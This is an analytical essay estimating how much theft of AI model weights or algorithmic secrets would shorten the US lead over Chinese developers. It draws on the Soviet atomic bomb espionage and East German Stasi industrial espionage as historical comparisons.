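# How far theft of AI model weights and algorithmic secrets would narrow a lead

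## What a lead in AI consists of and what a thief can take

A company or state can steal an AI developer's finished models, by taking their weights, or its unpublished research methods, known as algorithmic secrets, instead of developing its own. The usual worry is that such a theft would shorten a lead. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, US developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023. Their closest followers are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models). Most published work on the subject treats China as the thief, but the same reasoning applies to a rival company or another state.

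People in the field measure a lead as the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, which is also called the follower's lag. With a lag of seven months, the follower will match today's best model in seven months, by which time the leader will normally have a better one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to such a model. Compute means the hardware that developers use to train and run models, and the work that hardware does. Algorithms are the methods they use. Skilled people are in practice a fourth input, since somebody has to choose the methods and get them to work on thousands of chips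 at once.

Engineers first choose an architecture, the layout of the calculations the model will perform, and collect and clean a very large body of text and other data. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in this data, and the hardware adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, after each error. Post-training follows and costs much less. One well-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. The developer can then run the finished model to get answers or work from it, which is called inference.

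Better methods can do the same job as more hardware, so analysts measure effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. Developers of frontier models also increased their training compute about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold a year. A company that bought hardware at this pace but stopped improving its methods would fall behind within months, which is why its rivals want the methods as well as the models.

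### Weights and secrets

Anyone with a model's weights file and enough hardware can run the model and train it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as "immediate, deployable capability", which the thief gets without doing its own research. The file also reveals much of the model's architecture, but it does not contain the training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) is in much the same position, and can use and modify the model but cannot repeat the work that produced it.

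Stolen weights give a thief the model as it was when it was copied. A thief that copies a model in March and does nothing more with it still has the March model in December. To keep up, it must do follow-on research, which is the work needed to improve a stolen model or method and make its successor.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models with the same resources. In its report, RAND calls them "algorithmic insights" and groups them by when developers use them: before and during pretraining, in post-training, and at inference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their value with RLHF. A rival that stole the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though the theft would not have given it a new model to run. They therefore consider some secrets strategically more valuable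 than any single model.

A stolen method is worth little without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, so it requires far more from the thief than a stolen model does. It saves the thief the search for the method, which can be expensive. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the hardware also served other purposes, but they suggest that the final run was a small part of the expense.

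Some of the know-how is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not convey. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) gives the example of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Building one from stolen designs is hard, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, expects this barrier to weaken. Companies are writing down more of how they work so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can copy these records.

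Secrets also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a method stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others discover it themselves. They think some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Outsiders can infer some methods from a product's behaviour but not others. They did so with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A valuable idea can also be short enough to leak easily. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. The RAND report does not quantify what the theft of any particular method would be worth.

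Either form of theft differs from distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. Distillation requires only access to the model as a customer or through somebody else's account, and Chinese developers have already gained from it. A follower's present lag therefore already reflects whatever it can get that way.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure a lag, an analyst takes the follower's best model and counts how many months earlier one of the leader's models first scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The calculation shows how long the follower took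 to reach a level the leader had already passed. For a theft, the relevant figure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That time is still in the future, and past lags are the best available guide to it.

Two government bodies have published lags from their own tests: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* includes a figure from David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. The table lists these alongside Lohn's figure and two from Epoch AI.

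| Date (2026) | Who | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Lohn | Chinese models with US leaders; no test named | about half a year |
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, on tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| 29 May | Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, Epoch AI | best open-weight with best closed models since January, on a general index | 4 months |
| June | David Sacks, in Axios | China with the US; no test named | 6 to 9 months |
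| July | AISI | open-weight with closed models, on cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| 16 October | Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from comparing different groups. Edwards and Emberson compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the result is a reasonable proxy for China's lag, but it covers only a few months of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

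The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI found V4 about level with US models that were two months old. On CAISI's suite, which includes tests that are not public, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the test questions can end up in its training data, so the eight-month figure deserves more weight. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own paper as putting the gap at three to six months, which is more than its benchmarks suggested.

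Results also vary with the kind of task. AISI gave models 70 short exercises in separate cyber skills, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also warns that the result on the short exercises does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

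The same problem explains the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published in July after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking of text models, but Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's best model the month before. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on writing software exploits, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

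Gaps in score do not convert cleanly into months. Edwards and Emberson's four months correspond to 8 points on Epoch's index, which they compare to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, a pace at which 8 points would take about seven months. Part of the difference may be noise, since the uncertainty range on a single model's score can be wider than 8 points. A percentage is even harder to convert. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to "around 3 percent", which could correspond to a lead of one month or ten.

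Later estimates lean towards a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because US rules have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad and US developers have tightened their defences against distillation. This is a trade publication's forecast, and the firmest recent measurement it cites is Epoch's six to seven months. About seven months seems a reasonable central estimate for publicly released models, with a plausible range of four to nine.

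### Why a short lag limits what a theft can save

A thief that steals a model gains only the time it would otherwise have needed to build one as good. Suppose the leader finishes a model and the follower would match it L months later. The thief gets the weights d months after the leader finishes, and needs a further *a* months before it can use them effectively. This last interval is the adaptation time. The time saved is then

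L − d − a

and it can never exceed L. When the sum comes to zero or less, the theft has saved nothing, because the follower would have had an equally good model of its own by then.

A lead begins when the leader finishes a model, which is before the public sees it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, each of the models behind the best-known products spends months in internal use before its release. Public comparisons use release dates, so they understate the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the public lag at six to seven months and adds about two for models that US companies hold back. The two-month figure is a personal estimate and assumes that Chinese companies release their models quickly, for which ChinaTalk cites some evidence. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models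 nobody outside has seen. If he is right, the addition should be smaller.

If L were nine months and adaptation took two, figures chosen only for illustration, a theft on the day the leader finishes the model would save the thief seven months. A theft on the day of public release, two months later, would save five, and one five months after release would save nothing. The most valuable target is thus a model the developer has not yet released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, makes the same point and adds that some internal models exist to speed up AI research, so stealing one could help the thief build the next one.

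The limit can also rise. The present lag already includes what Chinese developers gain by following closely, through distillation, published ideas, cheaper second-hand training data and possibly past thefts. ChinaTalk estimates that without these China would be 13 to 14 months behind. That figure comes from a model of how far a shortage of compute should set developers back, and nobody has observed such a gap. But if it is roughly right, a leader that closed every other channel would make a successful theft about twice as valuable. L might also grow because US companies now use AI to speed up the development of their next models, according to CFR.

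A stolen algorithmic secret benefits a follower only for the months it would otherwise have taken to discover the method, read about it or hire someone who knew it. The follower can use the method in every model it trains during those months, so the total saving is harder to bound than the saving from one stolen weights file.

### The steps of the estimate

An analyst who wants to know how far theft would narrow a lead can work through five steps, in this order.

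1. Look at past cases in which a rival stole or copied a technology, and ask how many months or years it saved. The main one is the Soviet atomic bomb.
2. Estimate how likely a successful theft is over a given period, and what it would cost the leader to prevent one.
3. Check whether the thief has the compute to run what it took, and on what scale.
4. Check whether it has the people, methods and hardware for follow-on research. If it does not, the leader's next model restores the lead.
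5. Combine the answers: multiply the chance of a theft by the months it would save, after subtracting what the follower could have got through distillation anyway.

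## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States first tested and used one. By then, Soviet spies had sent home a detailed description of the American weapon, which Soviet designers copied. Estimates of the time espionage saved run from about a year and a half to a little over three years. The case is a useful test for AI because the Soviet Union had good scientists of its own and took unpublished research from the leader, much as a rival AI developer might. Historians can reconstruct most of what happened because Russian archives began to open in the 1990s and many participants lived long enough to give their accounts.

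### What the spies delivered

A fission bomb needs several kilograms of a metal that can sustain a runaway chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 works, but it makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and large enrichment plants must separate it from the rest. Plutonium also works. A nuclear reactor makes it from ordinary uranium, and chemists then extract it from the dangerously radioactive fuel. Producing these materials took most of the money and labour of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme.

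The earliest important secret came from Britain. In 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister who oversaw the work, passed the committee's report to Soviet intelligence, and it reached Moscow in October. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet project, says nobody acted on the report because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project only in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist, took charge of it a few months later.

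Soviet agents had less success in the United States at first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of espionage, calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB (its later name). Moscow sent its New York office a list of leading American scientists to approach, but the office recruited none of them. The GRU, the Soviet army's intelligence service, did a little better. It had Clarence Hiskey, a chemist working on enrichment at Columbia University, until the US Army learned of his meetings with a Soviet officer and posted him to rural Canada. It also had George Koval, an American with an engineering degree from Moscow. The US Army, unaware of this, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge, the enrichment site in Tennessee.

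The KGB's access to the American bomb project improved in 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, had come to the United States with the British delegation and was working on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method that proved best. In August he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Russell McNutt, an engineer with the firm designing the diffusion plant, also became a source that year. Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist, sought out a Soviet contact while on leave in October, and Moscow could compare his reports with Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos source, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, and they know little about what he handed over.

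Fuchs's material mattered most. From the end of 1944 he reported on properties of plutonium that Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no plutonium, and he described in some detail the bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. Soviet agents also reported the date of the test in advance, but were off by six days. At about the same time, Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over samples of enriched uranium.

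### How Kurchatov used it

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in late 1942 and wrote assessments of it for the Soviet leadership. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes one in which he wrote that espionage had allowed the project to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". Because he could not tell most of his scientists where his ideas came from, he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition when he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars. Yulii Khariton, who led the weapon design, saw some of the material. Many others assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem.

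Secrecy limited how much time the stolen information could save. Physicists who did not know that an answer existed had to find it themselves, and Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that they had to redo everything. The information saved time because Kurchatov could use it to decide which experiments were worth doing. Early in 1943, for instance, Soviet intelligence delivered detailed data on plutonium, which soon became the preferred route to a bomb.

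Some of the intelligence mainly confirmed what Soviet physicists had already worked out. In 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough for a bomb, but the German invasion kept them from publishing the paper. The MAUD report's figure was 25 pounds, or just over 11 kilograms. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German bomb project, was still unclear about the amount when he heard the news of Hiroshima. Kurchatov's group was therefore in a good position to recognise the report as genuine, while Beria was not.

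### Which stages it shortened

Soviet intelligence had reported on the bomb for years, but its reports did little to speed up the decision to build one. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for 400 more people for a project that employed roughly a thousand. Stalin had known of the American project for some time, but it was the bombing of Hiroshima that led him to make the bomb the state's highest priority two weeks later, on 20 August 1945. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people.

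Uranium was the scarcest input at the start. The Soviet Union had about five tonnes of it in 1945 and hardly any developed mines. In May 1945 a Soviet search party that included Khariton found a hidden store of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, the find saved a year in building the first reactor. Holloway puts the find at 100 tonnes of oxide, which would contain about 85 tonnes of uranium. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb workers, reports 45 tonnes of uranium and a saving of "perhaps a year's time". The two amounts may count different things.

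The saving seems real, but it applies to an experimental reactor. The later reactor that made plutonium for the bomb needed 150 tonnes, more than the store contained by either figure. The experimental reactor also kept its fuel, and was still running on it in 1996. The plutonium therefore depended mainly on new uranium, above all from the large ore deposits that Soviet prospectors found in eastern Germany in 1946. It is unclear how much sooner the bomb came because of Neustadt, and it could be much less than a year. The find also should not count towards the value of stolen secrets, because although Soviet intelligence helped to locate the uranium, the Soviet Union got it by occupying eastern Germany.

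Uranium soon stopped being the bottleneck. More than 250 survey teams found 50 deposits within the Soviet Union, and the national stock grew from 5 tonnes to 6,800 in the ten years after 1945. According to official figures, about half the project's workforce in 1951 was mining or prospecting for uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe.

The first Soviet reactor, F-1, started on 25 December 1946. Nunn May understood some of the problems the Americans had solved in building their plutonium reactors, and he confessed to writing an overall report on atomic energy for the Soviets. It is hard to say how much time his information saved, because the start date depended heavily on getting enough uranium.

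Stolen information helped least with plutonium production, which was slow and dangerous. The production reactor started on 10 June 1948 at Mayak, a new complex in the Urals. Kurchatov knew in advance about xenon poisoning, a build-up of waste products that can stop a reactor, and the reactor had enough margin to overcome it. But the chemical process for extracting the plutonium performed more than a thousand times worse than its designers had predicted, and chemists had to redevelop it with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. They had 8.7 grams of plutonium metal by the end of March 1949 and enough for a bomb by the end of June. Only about 40 per cent of the metal survived fabrication. Holloway recalls that engineers had to close the reactor for a year, but the stoppage must have been shorter to fit between June 1948 and the test.

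Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the reunion that the Soviets had contacts at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the American plutonium site, but that the practical know-how of reprocessing fuel, working the metal and fabricating weapons was virtually impossible to steal. The history of Soviet enrichment supports his account. Fuchs, Hiskey and McNutt had all worked on gaseous diffusion by 1944, yet the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

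Espionage helped most with weapon design. The simplest bomb fires one piece of fissile metal into another down a gun barrel, and Los Alamos originally planned to use plutonium this way. In 1944 its physicists found that reactor-made plutonium splits spontaneously so often that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. They turned to implosion, which uses shaped explosive charges to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Fuchs told Moscow about both the problem and the solution. Without him, Soviet physicists would probably have found the problem only after their own reactors had made some plutonium, in 1947 at the earliest, and would then have had to develop implosion themselves.

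Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. A proven design also reduced the risk of a failed test, which the designers had strong personal reasons to avoid. The copy worked when they tested it in August 1949. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of its own design 25 months later, on 24 September 1951.

### Estimates of the time saved

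The table compares the dates of the main technical steps. The last row is for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the fission bomb.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction in a reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 49 months |
| First fission bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months |

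The Soviet project took 32 months from first reactor to first bomb, against 31 in the United States, so it gained no ground in the period when it had the American design. The design may still have saved time, because the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and its western regions were in ruins, which made keeping up with the American pace an achievement. Estimating what theft contributed requires estimating how fast the Soviet Union would have gone without it.

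According to Carnegie Quarterly, a Soviet project with no intelligence about the American bomb would probably have produced its own by 1951 or 1952. That implies espionage saved between 16 and 40 months. Such a project would still have had its own pre-war physics and presumably everything the Americans had made public. The public information matters because Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and a few days after Nagasaki the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium at Mayak, said at the 1996 reunion that the report had helped, as had the stolen secrets.

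There is good evidence that Soviet physics was strong before the war. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that a RAND team had concluded, from papers published in 1939 and 1940, that Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any country's. Before 1940, Soviet physicists were running continental Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for studying atomic nuclei. A country with this background could have built a bomb by itself and could also make good use of other people's results.

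In 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which the US Congress supervised nuclear matters, estimated that espionage had saved the Soviets 18 months or more. Their report, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, argues that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This counterfactual measures the trial and error that the secrets would have spared the Americans. The same secrets could have saved the Soviets less time, because obtaining uranium and plutonium held them up in any case, or more, because they had fewer people to spare for dead ends.

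The staff also had to guess what Moscow had received. They credited the gain to Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. They did not include Hall. They ranked Pontecorvo second, while admitting that he might have passed nothing before he left. They also emphasized the enrichment secrets, which contributed nothing to the first bomb. The 18-month estimate may still be about right, but the argument for it is weak.

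Soviet participants have argued more about who deserves credit for the bomb than about how much time espionage saved. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim by some former intelligence officers that spies were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Barkovsky expressed a similar view in 1996. He thought intelligence had saved time but said the scientists had solved the scientific problems. His view deserves some weight because, as a career spy, he had reason to claim more for intelligence, although he was speaking to an audience of the scientists involved.

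The native Soviet design of 1951 offers a rough check. Plutonium for the first bomb was ready in the summer of 1949, so stolen design information could save only the time between then and when a native design would have been ready. If the designers had needed until September 1951 without help, the saving was about two years. They might have been faster had they not worked on the copy first, or slower without the experience it gave them. The evidence as a whole seems to best support a saving of about two years, give or take a year.

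In the formula *L* − *d* − *a*, the Soviet Union's unaided lag *L* was between five and a half and seven and a half years from the first American test. Fuchs's description of the bomb reached Moscow at about the time of that test, so *d* was close to zero. The adaptation time *a* was the whole four years the Soviets took to produce the plutonium and build the copy. Theft removed between a quarter and a little under half of the lag.

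### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union information about the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make forms of hydrogen fuse and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. In April 1946 he attended a Los Alamos conference on the classical Super, the design that Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's main advocate, favoured at the time. The design was meant to heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until a fusion reaction spread through the rest. Fuchs passed an account of this work to Moscow in 1948.

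The hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs passed to the Soviets was wrong. American calculations in 1950 showed that the deuterium would lose heat faster than the reaction could supply it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes a secret 1952 memorandum by Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe wrote that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, they must have met with the same failure. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a workable two-stage design, now called the Teller-Ulam design, in which energy from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller disputed Bethe's account. He thought the early ideas could well have led to the later one, and feared that Fuchs had betrayed radiation implosion, the use of radiation to compress the fuel.

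Both men were partly right about what had happened. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports the findings of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who worked from Russian presidential archives. Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, but Soviet scientists did not see what it was for, and neither did Teller or Ulam until 1951. Intelligence from the United States started Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb, but it also led Soviet scientists into the same dead end as the Americans, the classical Super. They kept trying to make it work until early 1954, about three years after the Americans had found a better design.

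In 1948 the Soviet leadership gave Fuchs's material to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different device, with layers of fissile and fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The stolen design, the classical Super, never worked. Two groups are too few for a firm comparison, and Zeldovich later helped to find the successful design. But the case shows that a stolen idea can delay the country that steals it when the leader has not yet found out that the idea is wrong.

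Hirsch and Mathews suggested that information also leaked through fallout. The first American two-stage test, in November 1952, left traces from which a competent laboratory could have inferred that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe thought that exploiting such a discovery would have taken about three years, the time that passed before the Soviet test. Later Russian evidence counts against this theory. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet officials were not even sure the 1952 test had been thermonuclear. They collected debris from the American tests of 1954 but did not use it to work out the design. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea.

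The Soviet project roughly matched the American pace on the fission bomb, when it had a stolen design to copy, but took about twice as long on the two-stage hydrogen bomb without one. The Soviets tested a fission bomb 48 months after Stalin's order of August 1945, and the Americans tested theirs 45 months after Roosevelt's approval in October 1941. President Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950, and Stalin signed decrees for his own within a month. The United States tested a two-stage bomb 33 months after Truman's announcement, and the Soviet Union did so after 69 months. The starting points differed and luck played a part, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the copied design was valuable.

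How far the Soviets lagged on the hydrogen bomb depends on which device is counted. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who described the Soviet Union as "a scant nine months" behind, based on its August 1953 device. By Reed and Kramish's figures, fusion supplied only 15 to 20 per cent of that device's yield. The lag on the two-stage bomb was 37 months.

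### The end of the American monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just over four years, much less time than American leaders had expected. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that US intelligence was less complacent but still wrong.

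| Date of forecast | Who | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | CIA, worst case | January 1950 |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | the same |

The last forecast in the table was made five days before the test. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date more than three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it. British intelligence had forecast January 1951.

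The CIA's main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Its analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little ore in the Soviet Union. In 1947 they had good evidence that the surveys were misleading. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, several times what the United States made in a year, and the only plausible use was to extract uranium metal. From this, analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they set the figure aside because it did not fit their estimate of the reserves. They also made no allowance for espionage, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

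The worst-case estimate of June 1947 came closest to the actual date of the Soviet test. It assumed that the Soviets had only just matched the first American reactor and would continue at the American pace. They did keep that pace, but their first reactor, F-1, had started five months earlier. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, so the 1949 test that shocked Washington was two years behind the Soviet plan.

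During its atomic monopoly, the United States had fewer weapons than most people supposed. Carnegie Quarterly gives its stockpile as 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and says that Fuchs kept Moscow informed of how small it was. This information may have been as useful to Stalin as the bomb's design. He believed that the Americans would try to use the bomb for political pressure, and the numbers showed that they could not yet seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. He blockaded Berlin in 1948, when the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

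After the Soviet test, the gap in weapons widened. The United States had about 170 bombs in 1949 and 300 in 1950, according to declassified figures, while Western estimates for the Soviet Union are one and about five. Holloway puts the Soviet stockpile at about a tenth of the American one around 1954 and thinks the ratio stayed there for most of the 1950s. The American arsenal grew from about 1,000 fission bombs in 1953 to perhaps 5,000 weapons in 1957, with many times the total explosive power. A later study at Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal but could have destroyed the country with its 1957 arsenal. Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the build-up took until the early 1970s. The Soviet Union needed more than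 twenty years after copying the bomb to build comparable forces, because factories, reactors and mines limited the rate of production.

The American response partly explains the gap. Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet test. In April 1950 an official review known as NSC-68 called for a large increase in military spending, which the Korean War helped to bring about. Raymond Franck of the US Air Force Academy writes in a foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) that American strategy had assumed a usable monopoly for about a decade, and that the test came at least five years too early. Stolen secrets helped the Soviet Union end the monopoly sooner, but it then faced a rival that was arming much faster.

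### What carries over to AI

Once a country could build an atomic bomb, it did not need the newest design to deter an attack, and a 1945 design was still a terrible weapon ten years later. A stolen AI model loses much of its value as developers release better ones every few months. The Soviet Union also had years to adapt what it stole. China now lags by about seven months, so if adapting a stolen model took it even a sixth as long as the Soviet Union needed, about eight months, it would gain nothing from the theft. AI would be more like the bomb if one capability turned out to be decisive, such as the ability to do most AI research without human help, since a thief might then need to steal only once.

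Kurchatov had the American design in 1945 but no bomb until 1949, because he needed a system of factories to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs no such system and can run the copied file on as many machines as they can supply. The supply of chips limits the thief roughly as the supply of uranium limited the Soviets. Stealing weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb and the means to duplicate it than to stealing a design. The Soviet figure of a quarter to a half of the lag is therefore a poor guide to stolen weights, and could be too low.

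Algorithmic secrets resemble what Fuchs supplied more closely than model weights do, so the Soviet experience seems informative about them. Fuchs's information was useful because Kurchatov's group could have got most of the way without it. It saved the most time where it helped them avoid a dead end, and the least where the work depended on practical skill. Having to hide the source also reduced its value. A company using stolen methods might face a similar but perhaps milder difficulty with its own engineers, since they can test a training method on a small model in days without knowing who thought of it.

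The classical Super shows that stolen research can mislead a follower. A leader's research files contain ideas that the leader will later abandon, and a follower who takes them at face value may pursue them for longer than the leader does. AI researchers can usually test an idea faster than physicists could test a hydrogen bomb, so the delay from following a bad idea should be shorter in AI.

The CIA expected the Soviets to be slow because it thought they were short of one input, and it kept that view despite its own evidence from Bitterfeld. Analysts who estimate a rival's lag in AI mainly from its supply of chips could make the same mistake.

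## What other copied technologies show about the limits of theft

The Soviet atomic bomb is a single case, and an unusual one, because Stalin gave its developers almost anything they asked for. Other thefts had less state support, and their results varied widely. Soviet engineers copied an American bomber in about two years, while East Germany stole electronics secrets for two decades and still fell further behind. Much of the difference seems to come from how much a thief can get from documents and how much it has to make or learn for itself.

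### East German industrial espionage

The best measurement of what stolen research did for a whole economy comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had informants in West German companies and universities and kept an electronic log of the technical information they sent. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the log to estimate that, without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

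According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), the log holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", and Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industries. About two thirds of the items they could match to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

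They calculated total factor productivity, the output that a branch gets from a given amount of labour and capital, for both Germanies. They then tested whether a branch's productivity gap narrowed faster over three years when more stolen information had arrived in the previous three, allowing for each country's patents, the initial size of the gap and lasting differences between branches. In the 2020 article, a one-standard-deviation increase in the information received (a large but not unusual difference) goes with a fall of about 7 per cent in the ratio of West to East German productivity.

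This correlation could mislead, for instance if the Stasi concentrated on branches that were going to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore checked it using only the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, which they think usually happened because the informants retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect more than doubled. They also found no sign that Stasi information predicted how fast 18 other developed countries gained on West Germany. The sample is small, though, and they had to use patents as a stand-in for research spending because nobody has consistent spending figures.

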